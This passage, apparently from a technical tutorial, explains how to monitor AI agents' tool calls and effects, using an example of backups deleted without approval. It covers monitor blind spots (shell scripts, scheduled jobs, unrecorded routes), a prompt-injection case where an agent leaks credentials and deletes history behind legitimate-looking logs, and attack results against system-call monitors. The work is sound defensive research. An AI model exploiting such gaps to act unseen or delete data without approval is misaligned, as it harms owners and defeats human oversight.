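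One of their rules concerns a program that steps through a collection of items. After it creates an iterator (c), it may fetch the next item (n) or update the collection (u), but must not fetch an item after an update. In the log `c2un`, the 2 stands for two lost events, each of which could be n or u. All four possibilities violate the rule because the log ends in an update followed by a fetch. The log `c2uu` is undecided because the gap may contain an update followed by a fetch. The run behind `cn2nn2` violated the rule, but every update fell in a gap, so the monitor misses the violation.

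A number in the log at least shows where events are missing and how many. The colleague's script is closer to what Kushwaha and colleagues call silent drop loss, in which any number of events may have vanished before each recorded one. The loss model also has to specify which kinds of event can vanish. If approvals can vanish as well as removals, a deletion that looks unapproved may have been approved. In the one-backup example, the monitor then can't reach a definite verdict from any trace of approvals and deletions. A record of tool calls from τ-bench has this problem because it omits the user's permission.

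A monitor can also estimate how likely a violation is. Stoller and colleagues did this in 2011 with a hidden Markov model, which assigns probabilities to moves between unseen states and to the events that each state produces. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci and Grosu, 2013) explains that while monitoring is switched off, the model alone updates the probability of each state. When monitoring resumes, new events correct the estimate. The calculation often had more than ten times the overhead of monitoring the events themselves, so later versions use precomputed tables or random samples. They also added "peek events", which are low-overhead readings of part of the program's state at the end of a gap. The inventory read serves the same purpose for the backups.

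*A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) illustrates the reasoning with an imaginary Mars rover that receives a message every 30 minutes. While the rover is acting autonomously, the message is a ping with probability 0.9, an order to go to maximum speed with probability 0.05, an order to stop with probability 0.03, or an order to go slowly with probability 0.02. If one message fails to arrive, the rover is still meant to be autonomous with probability 0.9. A ping in the next slot would confirm that it is, because the protocol allows pings only in that state.

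The rover can detect a missing message because one is due every half hour. Stoller and colleagues also knew where their gaps were, because a control mechanism switched the monitoring off, and they could learn their model from complete traces. Gaps in the backup server's trace aren't marked, and nobody has complete records of removals from which to estimate how often scripts run. Even a good estimate wouldn't show what happened in a particular episode. If scripts had removed backups without approval in 2% of past episodes, the owner would have reason to worry about this episode but couldn't tell whether it had happened again.

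### Modelling an open-ended agent's environment

All these methods need a description of what can happen unseen. Engineers can often write one for a machine with a fixed set of parts, but an agent with a shell can run almost any program and create new hidden events during an episode. If it schedules a clean-up job for 3:00 a.m., the server has a way to reach the backups that didn't exist when the engineer wrote the description.

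*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. A transition function predicts the next state from the current state and the proposed call, and the monitor blocks the call if the policy rejects the predicted state. The function could be one line long for `delete_backup`, but for `run_shell` it would have to predict what an arbitrary program does, which no algorithm can do in general. The function also has no input for changes other people make between calls, so the colleague's script would make its predictions wrong.

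A designer could instead try to learn the model from data. *ProbGuard* (2025) combines a simplified set of states with learned probabilities to anticipate unsafe behaviour. Such a model reflects the situations in its training data, which provide little basis for prediction when an agent finds a route that no earlier agent used. An engineer can shrink the modelling problem by removing some of the agent's tools, but that changes the system rather than the monitor.

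### Monitors that detect some violations and certify nothing

A monitor for a non-monitorable property can still be useful. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, point to a weaker condition, which requires that at least some traces lead to a definite verdict. The backup claim meets this condition even with hidden removals, because an unapproved deletion in the trace still produces the verdict "false".

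Hidden removals can make the owner's claim false, but they can't make it true again once the agent has deleted a backup without approval. An alarm is therefore as reliable as it would be on a server without hidden removals, while a "true" verdict could be wrong if a removal went unseen. So the engineer can deploy a monitor that reports only violations without first modelling every script on the server. The monitor still needs a complete record of approvals and evidence that each deletion call removed something.

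Ferrando and Cardoso also want a monitor to detect when it has reached an ugly prefix and stop, because a rover has little computing power to spare for a check that can no longer succeed. In the backup server case, the owner would know from the same signal that reading more of the log is pointless and that someone has to inspect the server or ask the colleague.

How much a partial monitor catches depends on the system around it. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* tested a monitor that makes the agent abstain when its tool calls show signs of trouble. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent abstained on 33.5% of tasks, and the share of wrong answers fell from 55.8% to 32.8% under one method of labelling answers. But the monitor mostly caught malformed calls. In a replay of runs where the harness had given the model each tool's parameter format, those calls largely disappeared, the main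 check flagged only 2.7% of runs, and the monitor did worse than abstaining at random. It also couldn't detect when an agent invented a result without calling any tool, because there was no observation to check.

False alarms limit how an owner can use a partial monitor's output. Kekatos and colleagues consider their five approval rules suitable for choosing runs for human review but not for blocking calls automatically, because the rules flagged so many benign runs.

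A greater danger is that people will take a report of no violations to mean that none occurred. When such a monitor finds no violation, its report should read something like "no unapproved `delete_backup` call; removals by shell commands, scripts and the expiry job not checked".

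## Designing a log that records effects as well as calls

An engineer could shorten that list of unchecked routes by recording the removals themselves, whatever caused them. Agent logs usually don't do this. According to *ExecWeave* (2026), observability products for following a running agent mostly cover the parts of the application that developers have instrumented. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) says that the common format, which stores a run as a set of timed steps, doesn't fully capture changes to external state.

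*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a developer asks a coding agent to summarise recent GitHub issues, one of which contains hidden instructions. The agent leaks the developer's cloud credentials and deletes the project's version history, but the logs contain only tool calls that look legitimate.

### The events inside one call

A single tool call can produce up to seven events. The table follows `delete_backup(mon)` through them.

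| Event | What has happened | In an ordinary trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requested | The model has written the call | call |
| Admitted | The harness or a monitor has allowed it to run | merged into the call |
| Dispatched | The request has left for the backup service | merged into the call |
| Acknowledged | The service has replied | return |
| Committed | The backup is gone and the agent can't withdraw the deletion | merged into the return |
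| Observed | A separate check has found the backup missing | absent |
| Reversed | The provider has restored the backup | absent |

The order of events can vary. A service may remove a backup before it replies, or reply at once and do the work later, as happened after the agent changed the retention setting. Some events may never occur. When the service refused the deletion, it acknowledged the request with an error and committed nothing.

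Several designs record some of these events separately. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), the runtime writes a request record for each irreversible call, then a decision record that names who approved or denied it. If the call is approved, the runtime also writes an "executed" or "error" record. The records for a call share a request identifier. The "executed" record depends on the host's own interface reporting success, so it is an acknowledgement in the table's terms.

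*LEANGUARD* (2026) adds a dispatch record, which the runtime writes before it invokes the tool. If the program crashes during the call, the log still shows that the call may have had an effect. An operation that the agent may perform only once becomes unavailable as soon as the runtime writes this record, so a second attempt can't start while the first is in progress.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) distinguishes effects from the information the runtime has about them. An effect either occurred or didn't, and "unknown" describes only the runtime's information. The paper's vocabulary also includes a relation linking an action to an earlier effect that it neutralises. A log of the PocketOS incident could use this relation to keep the deletion on record and add Railway's restoration as a second event.

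Designs also differ in when they count an effect as committed. *Cordon* (2026) defines the commit point as the moment when a side effect becomes durable or externally visible, and for a request to an outside service it uses the moment of dispatch. That is a cautious choice for a system that must decide whether to send the request. In a log it would be misleading, because a deletion request that the service refused would count as a committed effect.

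### Rules about events and states together

Once a log contains effects, a rule may need to refer both to an event and to the conditions under which it occurred. *State/Event-based Software Model Checking* (Chaki, Clarke and colleagues, 2004) presents a version of linear temporal logic that can express such rules. In this logic, a program is modeled as a graph whose states are labeled with basic statements and whose steps are labeled with events. A run is then an alternating sequence of states and events, s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on. An event in a formula is true if it is the next one to occur, and a statement is true if it describes the state just before that event.

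Their example is a surge protector that must not let an electrical current rise above a changing threshold. The event c2 means that the current changes to 2, and m is the threshold in force at that moment. With possible values 0, 1 and 2, the requirement is:

G((c2 → m = 2) ∧ (c1 → (m = 1 ∨ m = 2)))

A version with events alone needs three clauses, each banning certain changes in current between one threshold change and another. A version with states alone needs nine states instead of three, because each state must also store the last change in current. When values ranged from 0 to 8, the researchers' program checked the combined version in about 3 seconds, the state version in 25 and the event version in 374. These times are for checking a design in advance, so they don't predict how fast a monitor would run on a log, but a shorter rule is also easier to get right.

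For the backups, the difference matters if the owner can withdraw an approval. `O approved` stays true after the withdrawal, because the approval is still in the past. With a condition `permitted`, which is true from an approval until its withdrawal, the rule becomes `G(removed → permitted)`.

Someone still has to work out when `permitted` holds. Kowalski and Sergot (1986), in *A logic-based calculus of events*, introduced a method for this called the event calculus. The engineer lists which events start a condition and which end it, and the condition otherwise persists:

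- An approval starts `permitted`, and a withdrawal ends it.
- Creating or restoring a backup starts `exists`, and a removal ends it.

A condition holds at a given time if an earlier event started it and no event has ended it since. If the owner approves at 9:00 and withdraws approval at 9:20, a removal at 9:30 breaks the rule. The method assumes that a condition continues unless the log records an event that ended it, so if the log lacks the removal by the colleague's script, the backup will be listed as still existing.

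Kowalski (1992), in *Database Updates in the Event Calculus*, compares this with an ordinary database, where an update overwrites the earlier data. The update also doesn't show whether the world changed or the record was corrected. If an inventory entry for Monday's backup switches from "present" to "missing", either someone removed the backup or someone corrected an earlier mistake. He describes databases that distinguish the two by storing both when a fact held in the world and when the database stored it.

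An effect log needs to record both when an effect happened and when the log received the record of it. Suppose the storage system removes a backup at 2:00, the owner approves the removal at 8:30, and the log receives the removal record at 9:00. If the log stored only the time of receipt, the removal would appear to come after the approval.

### Indexing events by the objects they touch

Process mining, which reconstructs how an organisation works from its event records, has faced a related problem. Traditional logs assign each event to exactly one case, such as an order. Berti, Koren and colleagues (2023) point out in *OCEL (Object-Centric Event Log) 2.0 Specification* that most real events involve several objects, and that forcing them into single cases can produce misleading results. On the example server, `delete_volume(vol-7)` might remove two backups. An analyst filing events by backup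 would count two deletions, while one filing them by episode would have nowhere to put the overnight expiry job.

In OCEL 2.0, an event can link to any number of objects, and each link has a label for the object's role. The volume deletion could link to `vol-7` as its target and to both backups as things it removed. Objects can also link to each other, for instance to show that Monday's backup is part of `vol-7`. Their attributes can change over time, as the retention period did when it fell from thirty days to one. The owner could then retrieve every event linked to Monday's backup, across all episodes and users.

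The standard records a time for each attribute change. If the agent and a colleague both act at that time, the log doesn't show which of them made the change. *Object-Centric Event Logs* (2024) therefore proposes linking each change directly to the event that caused it. Filling in that link requires evidence of what caused the change, and some systems organise this evidence as a provenance graph.

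Links are also only as reliable as the program that supplies them. Someone has to know that Monday's backup was on the volume. *Small agents should know what their tools do* has developers declare a footprint for each tool, meaning the data it reads and writes. These footprints could supply many of the links, but they are predictions of what a call will do. The engineer would still have to compare them with the recorded changes, much as the EffectMatch system distinguishes approved changes from observed ones.

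### The backup rule over observed removals

With removals in the log, the engineer can give the monitor the owner's claim directly:

G(removed → O approved)

Here `removed` is an event that the storage system records whenever a backup disappears. The approval must again be for the same backup. If the owner never withdraws an approval, the simpler `O approved` is enough. The table compares this rule with the original rule about `delete_backup` calls in the five episodes where nobody approved anything.

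| Episode | Rule about calls | Rule about removals | Condition for the new verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shell command | holds | broken | The recorder captures file deletions as well as requests to the backup service |
| Retention setting | holds | broken | Recording continues overnight |
| Disk volume | holds | broken | The log links the volume to the backups on it |
| Colleague's script | holds | broken | The recorder covers other users' programs |
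| Refused deletion | broken | holds | Only completed removals produce a `removed` event |

Most of these conditions depend on where the engineer places the recorder. If all of them hold, the new rule matches the owner's claim in all five episodes. The new log also distinguishes the two runs that left the same trace when the colleague's script acted unseen, because it records the removal the script made before the approval.

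The new rule can't prevent a deletion, because the backup is already gone when the monitor reads the event. The engineer should therefore keep the rule about calls as a check that runs before each call, which also preserves the warning from the refused deletion.

Better removal records don't improve the approvals. *LEANGUARD* has a machine-checked proof that a confirmation exists and that the agent hasn't already used it, but the proof doesn't cover the step that turns free conversation into a record of consent. In the experiments, a separate model call replaced the confirmation screen, and its errors could create false consent records.

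Timing can also cause errors, because the harness records the approvals and the storage system records the removals. If their clocks may differ by five seconds, a removal made two seconds before an approval can appear to follow it. The monitor should report such close pairs as undecided.

### Recording every write or comparing snapshots

The engineer can learn about removed backups by having the storage system record each change, or by having a program list the backups at intervals and compare each listing, or snapshot, with the previous one.

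Comparing snapshots shows only the net change, so it would have missed the short-lived directory that `audit.py` created. Write records would have caught it. Snapshots also lose the order of events, so the monitor needed an extra inventory read before each approval.

A snapshot doesn't depend on how the agent made a change. A complete listing will lack a deleted backup whether the agent used `rm` or deleted the whole volume, but a write record exists only if the recorder covered the method the agent used.

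Each method can therefore be used to check the other. Suppose a listing at 9:00 contains Monday's and Tuesday's backups, and the only removal in the write records from 9:00 to 10:00 is that of Tuesday's backup. If Monday's backup is missing from the 10:00 listing, something removed it without producing a record. A match is weaker evidence that the records are complete, because an unrecorded change could have been undone before the second listing.

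The shorter the interval between snapshots, the more likely they are to catch a brief change. Suppose an agent makes a private file public for 20 seconds, and a program checks the file's setting every 60 seconds. If the exposure starts at a random point between checks, the program detects it only if the next check comes within 20 seconds, so the probability is 20/60, or one in three. In general, the probability of detecting an exposure of length d with a checking interval T is d/T, up to a maximum of 1. Three 20-second exposures at unrelated times would give a 70% chance of detecting at least one, since 1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70.

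The calculation fails if the timing of the exposure isn't random relative to the checks. The program would never catch a job that publishes the file 5 seconds after every check and hides it 20 seconds later. If the program checked at a new random moment in each minute, it would have a 31% to 33% chance of catching each exposure, whatever the job's schedule. It would be certain to catch each one only if its checks were at most 20 seconds apart.

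A version counter that increases with every write would let the next check detect that the setting had changed, even if its value was the same as before. *LEANGUARD* uses digests, which are short fingerprints computed from the state on which an authorisation depends. A digest would miss the change because it would return to its earlier value once the file was private again. Neither method would show whether someone downloaded the file during the 20 seconds it was public, which requires a record of reads.

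### Measuring how complete a log is

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures that apply to logs like these. Both start from the policy-relevant steps in a run, such as tool calls, file operations and approvals, which the system's deployer has to specify.

- Action coverage rate is the share of those steps that appear in the log at all.
- Record fidelity is the average, over the steps that do appear, of the share of necessary fields that the log contains. The necessary fields are the smallest set from which someone could reconstruct the step's external effect.

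Suppose five relevant steps occur on the example server: an approval, a deletion by the agent, a change to the retention setting, a removal by the expiry job and a removal by the colleague's script. The agent's trace contains the first three, so its action coverage rate is 3/5, or 0.6. If the approval and deletion entries are complete, but the retention entry has only one of four details (the new period, but not the old period, the affected backups or the time of their removal), record fidelity is (1 + 1 + 1/4)/3 = 0.75.

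To calculate coverage, the engineer needs a list of all the relevant steps, including those the log missed. In a test, the engineer can produce that list by making known changes through each route. In production, a score calculated from the log alone would leave the colleague's script out of both the numerator and the denominator.

A log can also have a high fidelity score despite a serious gap, because each field of an entry counts equally. If approval entries omitted only the backup's identifier, nobody could check the backup rule. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that a rule is undecidable from a log if none of the relevant entries contain a field the rule requires, however many events the log holds.

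Nian and colleagues' empirical results concern related questions. They scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The researchers treat these findings as indirect evidence, arguing that a system with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

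Aegis is a program that checks and records each tool call before it runs. Its developers, who also built the scanner, report that it blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. They have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

### Cost, privacy and low-level records

Recording more events takes time and storage. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call and 23.1 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond. But Aegis records calls, and a single shell command can write thousands of files, so these figures don't measure the overhead of recording every write.

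Designers can also cut the number of event types. *ESAA* (2026), a logging design for coding agents, began with 15, including one for the change an agent proposes and another for the file write then made by the orchestrator, the program in charge. A case study used only five, dropping the file-write event because readers could infer the write from an agent having claimed and completed a task. That inference is reasonable where the orchestrator applies every change itself. On the backup server, it would bring back the assumption that a successful call had its intended effect. A safer way to keep that server's log small would be to record every write to the backups and their settings and ignore the rest of the disk.

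A detailed log can also contain personal data that the company has no good reason to keep. Nian and colleagues suggest recording only the fields that a policy needs, and using redaction, encryption and hashed summaries. The backup rule needs identifiers, times and approvals, but none of the backups' contents. Hashing is weak protection for data such as phone numbers, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established which privacy measures leave a log detailed enough for an audit.

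The remaining objection is that operating system records are too low-level to interpret. An entry might show that process 4127 deleted a file, but not which task the deletion was part of. *ExecWeave* addresses this by joining records from the agent and the operating system in one graph. For each link between the two, the graph records its source, whether it was inferred, and its causal status. A reader can then distinguish a recorded connection from a guess based on, say, two events happening close together.

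*AgentLoupe* (2026) labels each action as it occurs with an identifier for the model interaction that led to it. It does this inside the operating system's kernel, and the label passes to the processes, files and network connections that the action touches. If an agent wrote `tidy.sh` and a scheduler ran it that night, the label is meant to pass through the file to the deletion. But a kernel can label only activity on its own machine, so to trace a deletion inside a provider such as Railway, the company would still need the provider's records.

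## Making sure no route to an effect goes unrecorded

An effect log can show that an effect didn't happen only if every route to that effect leaves a record. If the provider can delete Monday's backup without telling the company, the backup could be missing even though the log is empty. Computer security engineers faced a similar problem around 1970, when users who shared a computer could write their own programs and some users might be hostile.

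### The reference monitor

In 1972, James Anderson's study for the US Air Force described the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks a program's attempts to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. It must resist tampering, run on every attempt, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. The study judged one commercial operating system of the time too large because, with its supporting software, it ran to at least 200,000 instructions.

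The requirement that the monitor run on every attempt became known as complete mediation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it as a design principle: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." For an agent, every route to a protected effect must pass through the monitor.

Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. His execution monitor follows a running program and stops it when the next step would break a policy. The decision depends only on the steps so far, not on what the program will do later or would have done in another run. The backup rule is a safety property, but the rule that a confirmation must follow each refund is not.

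A monitor can enforce a safety property only if it can stop the step that would violate it. A monitor attached to the agent can't stop the overnight expiry job, so it would have to act earlier, on the `set_retention` call.

### Why one missing route is enough

Suppose the backup service records every removal it carries out, and `run_shell` is the only other way to remove a backup. If the agent uses `run_shell` to run `tidy.sh`, the trace and the service's log look the same whether the script compresses old logs or removes Monday's backup, `mon.tar`. A checker that reads only these records can't tell whether the backup still exists.

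Recording more of the other routes doesn't make up for leaving one unrecorded. A log that covers nine routes out of ten supports the claim that nobody removed a backup through those nine, but any number of backups could have been removed through the tenth. Agents may also use the tenth route more than before, as the blocked agents in the τ-bench experiment showed.

### Listing the routes

The engineer should start from the effects, because a list that starts from the agent's tools will leave out any route that isn't a tool. The protected effect "a backup is gone" should also include overwriting. If a program overwrites `mon.tar` with an empty file, the name is still there but the owner has lost the backup.

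For each effect, the engineer then works backwards:

1. List every program and person that can cause the effect directly.
2. Add anything that can change what those programs do, such as a setting they read, a script they run or a credential they use.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing new.

The agent has a route to an effect if it can control anything on the finished list. For example, the backup service can delete backups, and it reads a retention setting that `set_retention` changes. The tool therefore goes on the list, even though it deletes nothing itself.

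The engineer must then record, block or declare each route. Recording leaves the route open and logs each effect. Blocking closes the route, which limits what the agent can do. Declaring leaves the route open and unrecorded but names it in every verdict, which narrows the claim. The table shows one possible set of choices for the backup server.

| Kind of route | Example | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
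| Named tool | `delete_backup` | Record: the service logs each removal |
| Named tool | `delete_volume` | Block: the provider refuses to delete a volume that holds backups |
| General code execution | `run_shell` | Block: the shell runs under an account that can't change `/backups` |
| Network | A script's request to the provider's web interface | Block: a proxy refuses such requests from the agent's machine |
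| Credentials | A provider password in a configuration file | Block: the company moves it to a machine that the agent can't reach |
| Scheduled job | The expiry job or the colleague's script | Record: the storage system logs removals by every account |
| File that another program reads | A list of folders that a nightly clean-up empties | Block: the agent's account can't edit the list |
| Outside party | The provider's own staff | Declare |

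Several of these choices depend on separate accounts. Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the entity that receives authorisations, which makes it the unit of accountability. If the agent's shell and the backup service share an account, they are a single principal, and the storage system can't refuse the shell's deletions without also refusing the service's.

### A recount of 59 paths

*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) includes an inventory of this sort for Anima OS, an operating system that Son wrote. Its kernel, the most privileged part of the system, contains a gateway that checks tool calls. Agents make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. A test program listed the direct paths from agents to the system and recorded how the gateway handled each one.

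| Kind of path | Total | Checked | No check needed | Unchecked, but reaches a resource |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functions for agents in the sandbox | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Registered MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls by ordinary programs | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| All paths | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

The paths that need no check either return only descriptive information or touch no protected resource. The six gaps include calls that store data and send messages. An earlier version claimed "123 paths, 100% mediated", but Son withdrew the claim after the recount.

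The breakdown is more useful than the overall share, 43 of 59 or about 73%, because it shows which claims still hold. Someone could still argue that no sandboxed agent changed a file without going through the gateway, but could not rule out that some program on the machine sent an unchecked message. The overall share doesn't measure safety, because ten of the other 16 paths are harmless, while any one of the remaining six could undermine a claim that something did not happen.

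This is one author's count of their own system, from a single start-up of the machine. The count also depends on the kernel and the sandbox having no flaw that opens another path. Even on a checked path, when several programs run at once, the file behind a name can change between the gateway's check and the tool's use of it. Son leaves such races out of scope.

### Where to put the monitor

A monitor's position determines which routes pass through it and how much detail it can capture about each action. In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, Errico (2026) compares wrappers, gateways and kernel monitors by reasoning about their designs, without measuring them. The table adds the network proxy and the protected resource itself.

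| Position | What it can record | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrapper in the agent framework | The tool, its arguments, the user's request and the conversation | Calls outside the wrapped code, and what happens inside a tool |
| Gateway between agent and tools | The tool, its arguments and its result | Shell commands, local file access and direct network requests |
| Network proxy | Destinations, plus the content of web requests that it can decrypt | Changes to local files, and the content of other encrypted traffic |
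| Operating-system calls | Files opened or deleted, programs started, connections made | The purpose of these operations, and their effects on other machines |
| Protected resource | Every change to that resource, whoever asked for it | The agent's task, and changes to anything else |

Recording methods with more context tend to have less complete coverage. According to Errico, a wrapper has the most context, because it runs inside the agent's program and can read the original request. It is also the easiest to leave out, since a developer may add a tool and forget to wrap it. A kernel monitor covers every system call by the programs it watches, but has no access to the user's request. For rules that depend on context, Errico's specification therefore accepts kernel monitoring only as a backstop.

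How a monitor fails matters as much as where it sits. In Errico's gateway design, tool calls fail while the gateway is unavailable. Developers can instead configure a wrapper to let calls through. This keeps the agent working, but effects during the outage may go unrecorded, so the record can't support a claim that an effect didn't occur in that period.

A company that rents an agent running entirely on a vendor's computers can't install a wrapper, gateway or kernel monitor. Errico proposes that the vendor consult the customer's policy service before each tool runs and wait for the answer. The customer would still depend on the vendor to consult it every time.

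### Why a system call doesn't look like an email

An ordinary program can't operate a disk or a network card directly. It asks the kernel to do so through a system call, such as `open` for a file, `connect` for a network connection or `write` to send out data. To send an email, a mail program composes the message in its own memory, connects to a server, encrypts the message and passes the encrypted bytes to the kernel. A system-call monitor can record which program made the connection, where it went and how many bytes followed, but it can't read the recipient or the text because they are encrypted. Saving a document can also end in a `write`, so the monitor can't identify an email from the name of the call.

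*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives another example of this semantic gap. Installing a software package and sending stolen data to an attacker can both appear as a connection to an address on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic.

The gap is smaller for local files, where the kernel handles a request to delete `/backups/mon.tar` in nearly the same terms the owner would use. But if a provider such as Railway stores the backups, a deletion is again just a few encrypted bytes sent to a web address at the kernel level. A gateway would record the call as `delete_backup(mon)`, but it would miss a second file that the same tool also deleted. Tools such as AgentSight try to connect kernel events with the agent's activity.

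### Monitoring system calls

AgentBouncer, which Joos and Pradel built for coding agents, checks system calls and web traffic. When a tool makes a system call that involves a file, a process or the network, the Linux kernel holds the call until AgentBouncer allows it or returns a permission error. Through these checks, AgentBouncer lets a tool connect only to its own machine or to a proxy, so all outside traffic goes through the proxy. The proxy decrypts web requests so that AgentBouncer can examine their addresses and contents.

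AgentBouncer settles most requests, such as those to run standard system programs, with a fixed list of 60 permissions. It reuses earlier decisions for most of the rest and sends what remains to a language model, along with the user's task and the current tool call. In an average run without an attack, the model decided only 7.8 of 28,167 requests.

Joos and Pradel tested 340 attacks, made by combining 85 harmful goals with four ways of delivering them during ordinary programming tasks. They compared AgentBouncer with several other defences, including Drift, which checks tool calls against a plan, and AgentSentinel, which reads system events after they occur and kills the process if one looks unsafe.

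| Defence | Attacks that took effect | Tasks solved when there was no attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| Drift | 83.53% | 67.06% |
| AgentSentinel | 33.82% | 76.47% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% |

Drift did badly because many of the attacks left no sign in the tool calls. AgentSentinel had more information, but in 24 attacks the full harm occurred even though it killed the process. It also classified the connection to the attacker as safe in 32 of 100 network attacks, compared with 2 for AgentBouncer. Joos and Pradel link this result to the semantic gap, since AgentSentinel couldn't read the address or content of a web request. AgentBouncer's additional checks increased the average time for an attack-free task from 60 to 108 seconds.

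The 10.59% matters less to someone who only wants a complete record. In most of the successful attacks, the goal was a step that didn't look clearly harmful, such as reading a possibly sensitive file, and AgentBouncer let it through. The monitor received these requests but misjudged them, so a log of all requests would still contain them. A designer who only needs a record can leave out the language model, which also fails Anderson's third requirement because nobody can test its judgement completely.

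A designer who needs to prevent attacks has a harder choice, because strict blocking can also stop the agent from completing its tasks. When Joos and Pradel removed the model and refused everything outside the fixed list, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24% of its tasks.

AgentBouncer also has gaps in what it can observe. The input to its model identifies the file a program is trying to write to but doesn't include the content. For connections that aren't web requests, the input includes only the destination and port, so an email sent through an ordinary mail protocol wouldn't look like an email. An attack step may also appear safe if its effect comes after the run, for instance when a later automated job executes the agent's code. Joos and Pradel tested a single agent, and others may behave differently.

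*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) protects a list of named assets without using a language model to decide on individual system calls. Before a task starts, a person gives each asset one of three labels. "Allow" adds no restriction, "deny" blocks access, and "no egress" lets a program read the asset but then cuts off that program's network access. The network cutoff spreads to any program that program starts, to the files it writes, and to any program that reads those files. The launcher holds the task back until the kernel has loaded these rules, so none of the agent's code runs before they apply.

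If the engineer marked `/backups` as "deny", the kernel would refuse to let the agent's shell delete Monday's backup, whether the command was in the trace or hidden in `tidy.sh`. The colleague's script would be unaffected because it isn't part of the agent's task. The rule also wouldn't block a request to delete a backup at the provider, because that wouldn't count as access to `/backups`.

Cui and colleagues ran 19 security tests 30 times each, and all 570 runs passed. The repetitions show that the results are stable, but they cover no routes beyond those in the 19 tests, which the researchers designed around their own threat model. According to Anderson's earlier study, a system's security is still unknown after a team of testers fails to break into it. In benchmarks that did little except open and read files, ContractWarden added about 12–13% to the running time on a virtual machine and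 36–62% on a physical one.

ContractWarden excludes assets that nobody listed, some kinds of communication between programs, and very deeply nested folders. It also blocks and records actions separately, so if the buffer for audit events fills up, the kernel still refuses forbidden actions but the log loses entries. ContractWarden counts the lost entries, and there were none in the tests. An engineer who relies on such a log to show that something didn't happen should also check that count.

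### Keeping the credentials in one place

Monitoring system calls does not cover effects on other machines. For these, the company can make the protected resource accept changes from only one program. The agent can then write any script, but a request to delete a backup fails without the right credential. The engineer no longer has to foresee every command, and the inventory only has to list the accounts that can delete backups and whatever can influence their owners.

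He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, built such a program for cloud services. The agent has no credentials for changing production systems. It sends the broker a request with a certificate from a separate approval system. The broker checks that:

- the signature is valid and the request matches what the certificate approves;
- nobody has used or revoked the certificate, and it hasn't expired;
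- the policy is the same, and the target hasn't changed too much since approval.

If the request passes, the broker obtains a temporary credential, makes the change and signs a record of the result. It also signs a record of each refusal. The credential grants as little access as the cloud service permits. Some services can limit it to one kind of action on one resource but not to particular settings, so a proxy has to check those.

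The broker added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to a change in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and 136.9 milliseconds to a firewall change on Amazon's cloud. He and Yu also tested nine faults or attacks, such as reused certificates and requests that didn't match their approvals, with 1,000 cases of each, and no unauthorised change got through. In every scenario they report, a check in the broker or its proxy stopped the request, so the tests don't show whether the cloud service would reject a request that never went to the broker.

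He and Yu acknowledge that a broker outage would stop all changes by agents, and that moving an existing company to this arrangement is complicated. The broker also carries out a harmful request if the approval system has certified it. On the backup server, an approved retention change would pass every check. The expiry job would later delete Monday's backup without sending the broker a request, so the storage system would still need its own record of deletions.

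### Does the guarantee only restate its assumption?

He and Yu prove that, under their assumptions, an agent can't change a production system without a valid certificate for that change. In the proof's first case, an agent goes directly to the cloud service. The attempt fails because He and Yu assume that the service accepts changes only from the broker and the temporary identities it issues. So for this case, the theorem assumes what the owner wants to find out.

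But the assumption is about permissions, while the conclusion covers anything the agent might do. Permissions are much easier to check than behaviour, because a company has a limited number of accounts and an engineer can examine them before any agent runs. To check behaviour directly, the engineer would have to predict every program a language model might write.

To test the assumption, the engineer can log in to each account that should have no deletion rights, try to delete a test backup and confirm that the storage system refuses. The engineer can also delete a test backup through each recorded route and check that the removal appears in the log. While the system is in use, a mismatch between the backup listings and the recorded removals would suggest that the engineer has overlooked a route.

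These tests can show that the assumption is false. A recount contradicted Son's claim of full coverage. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations that should have been isolated.

A passed test applies only to the permissions that existed at the time. If on Tuesday an administrator gives the colleague's account the right to delete backups, Monday's test no longer supports the owner's claim. The storage system should therefore record permission changes as well as deletions, and the engineer should repeat the tests whenever someone adds an account, a tool or a scheduled job.

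## Specifying and testing what each tool call changes

Suppose the engineer has blocked or recorded every route, and the trace shows that `delete_backup(mon)` returned "ok". The engineer still has to know what `delete_backup` does to conclude that Monday's backup is gone and Tuesday's is still there. The model's tool description helps little because it mainly explains which arguments to supply. The engineer needs an effect contract, which states what must be true before a tool call and what the call changes.

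### Preconditions and effects

In 1969 Tony Hoare introduced a notation for reasoning about programs, now known as the Hoare triple and written {P} C {Q}. It means that if P is true before the program C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. For example:

{Monday's backup is present} `delete_backup(mon)` {Monday's backup is absent}

This triple does not cover a call that never finishes, or one made when the backup was already missing. Even a program that deleted every backup on the server would satisfy it, so a contract also needs frame conditions.

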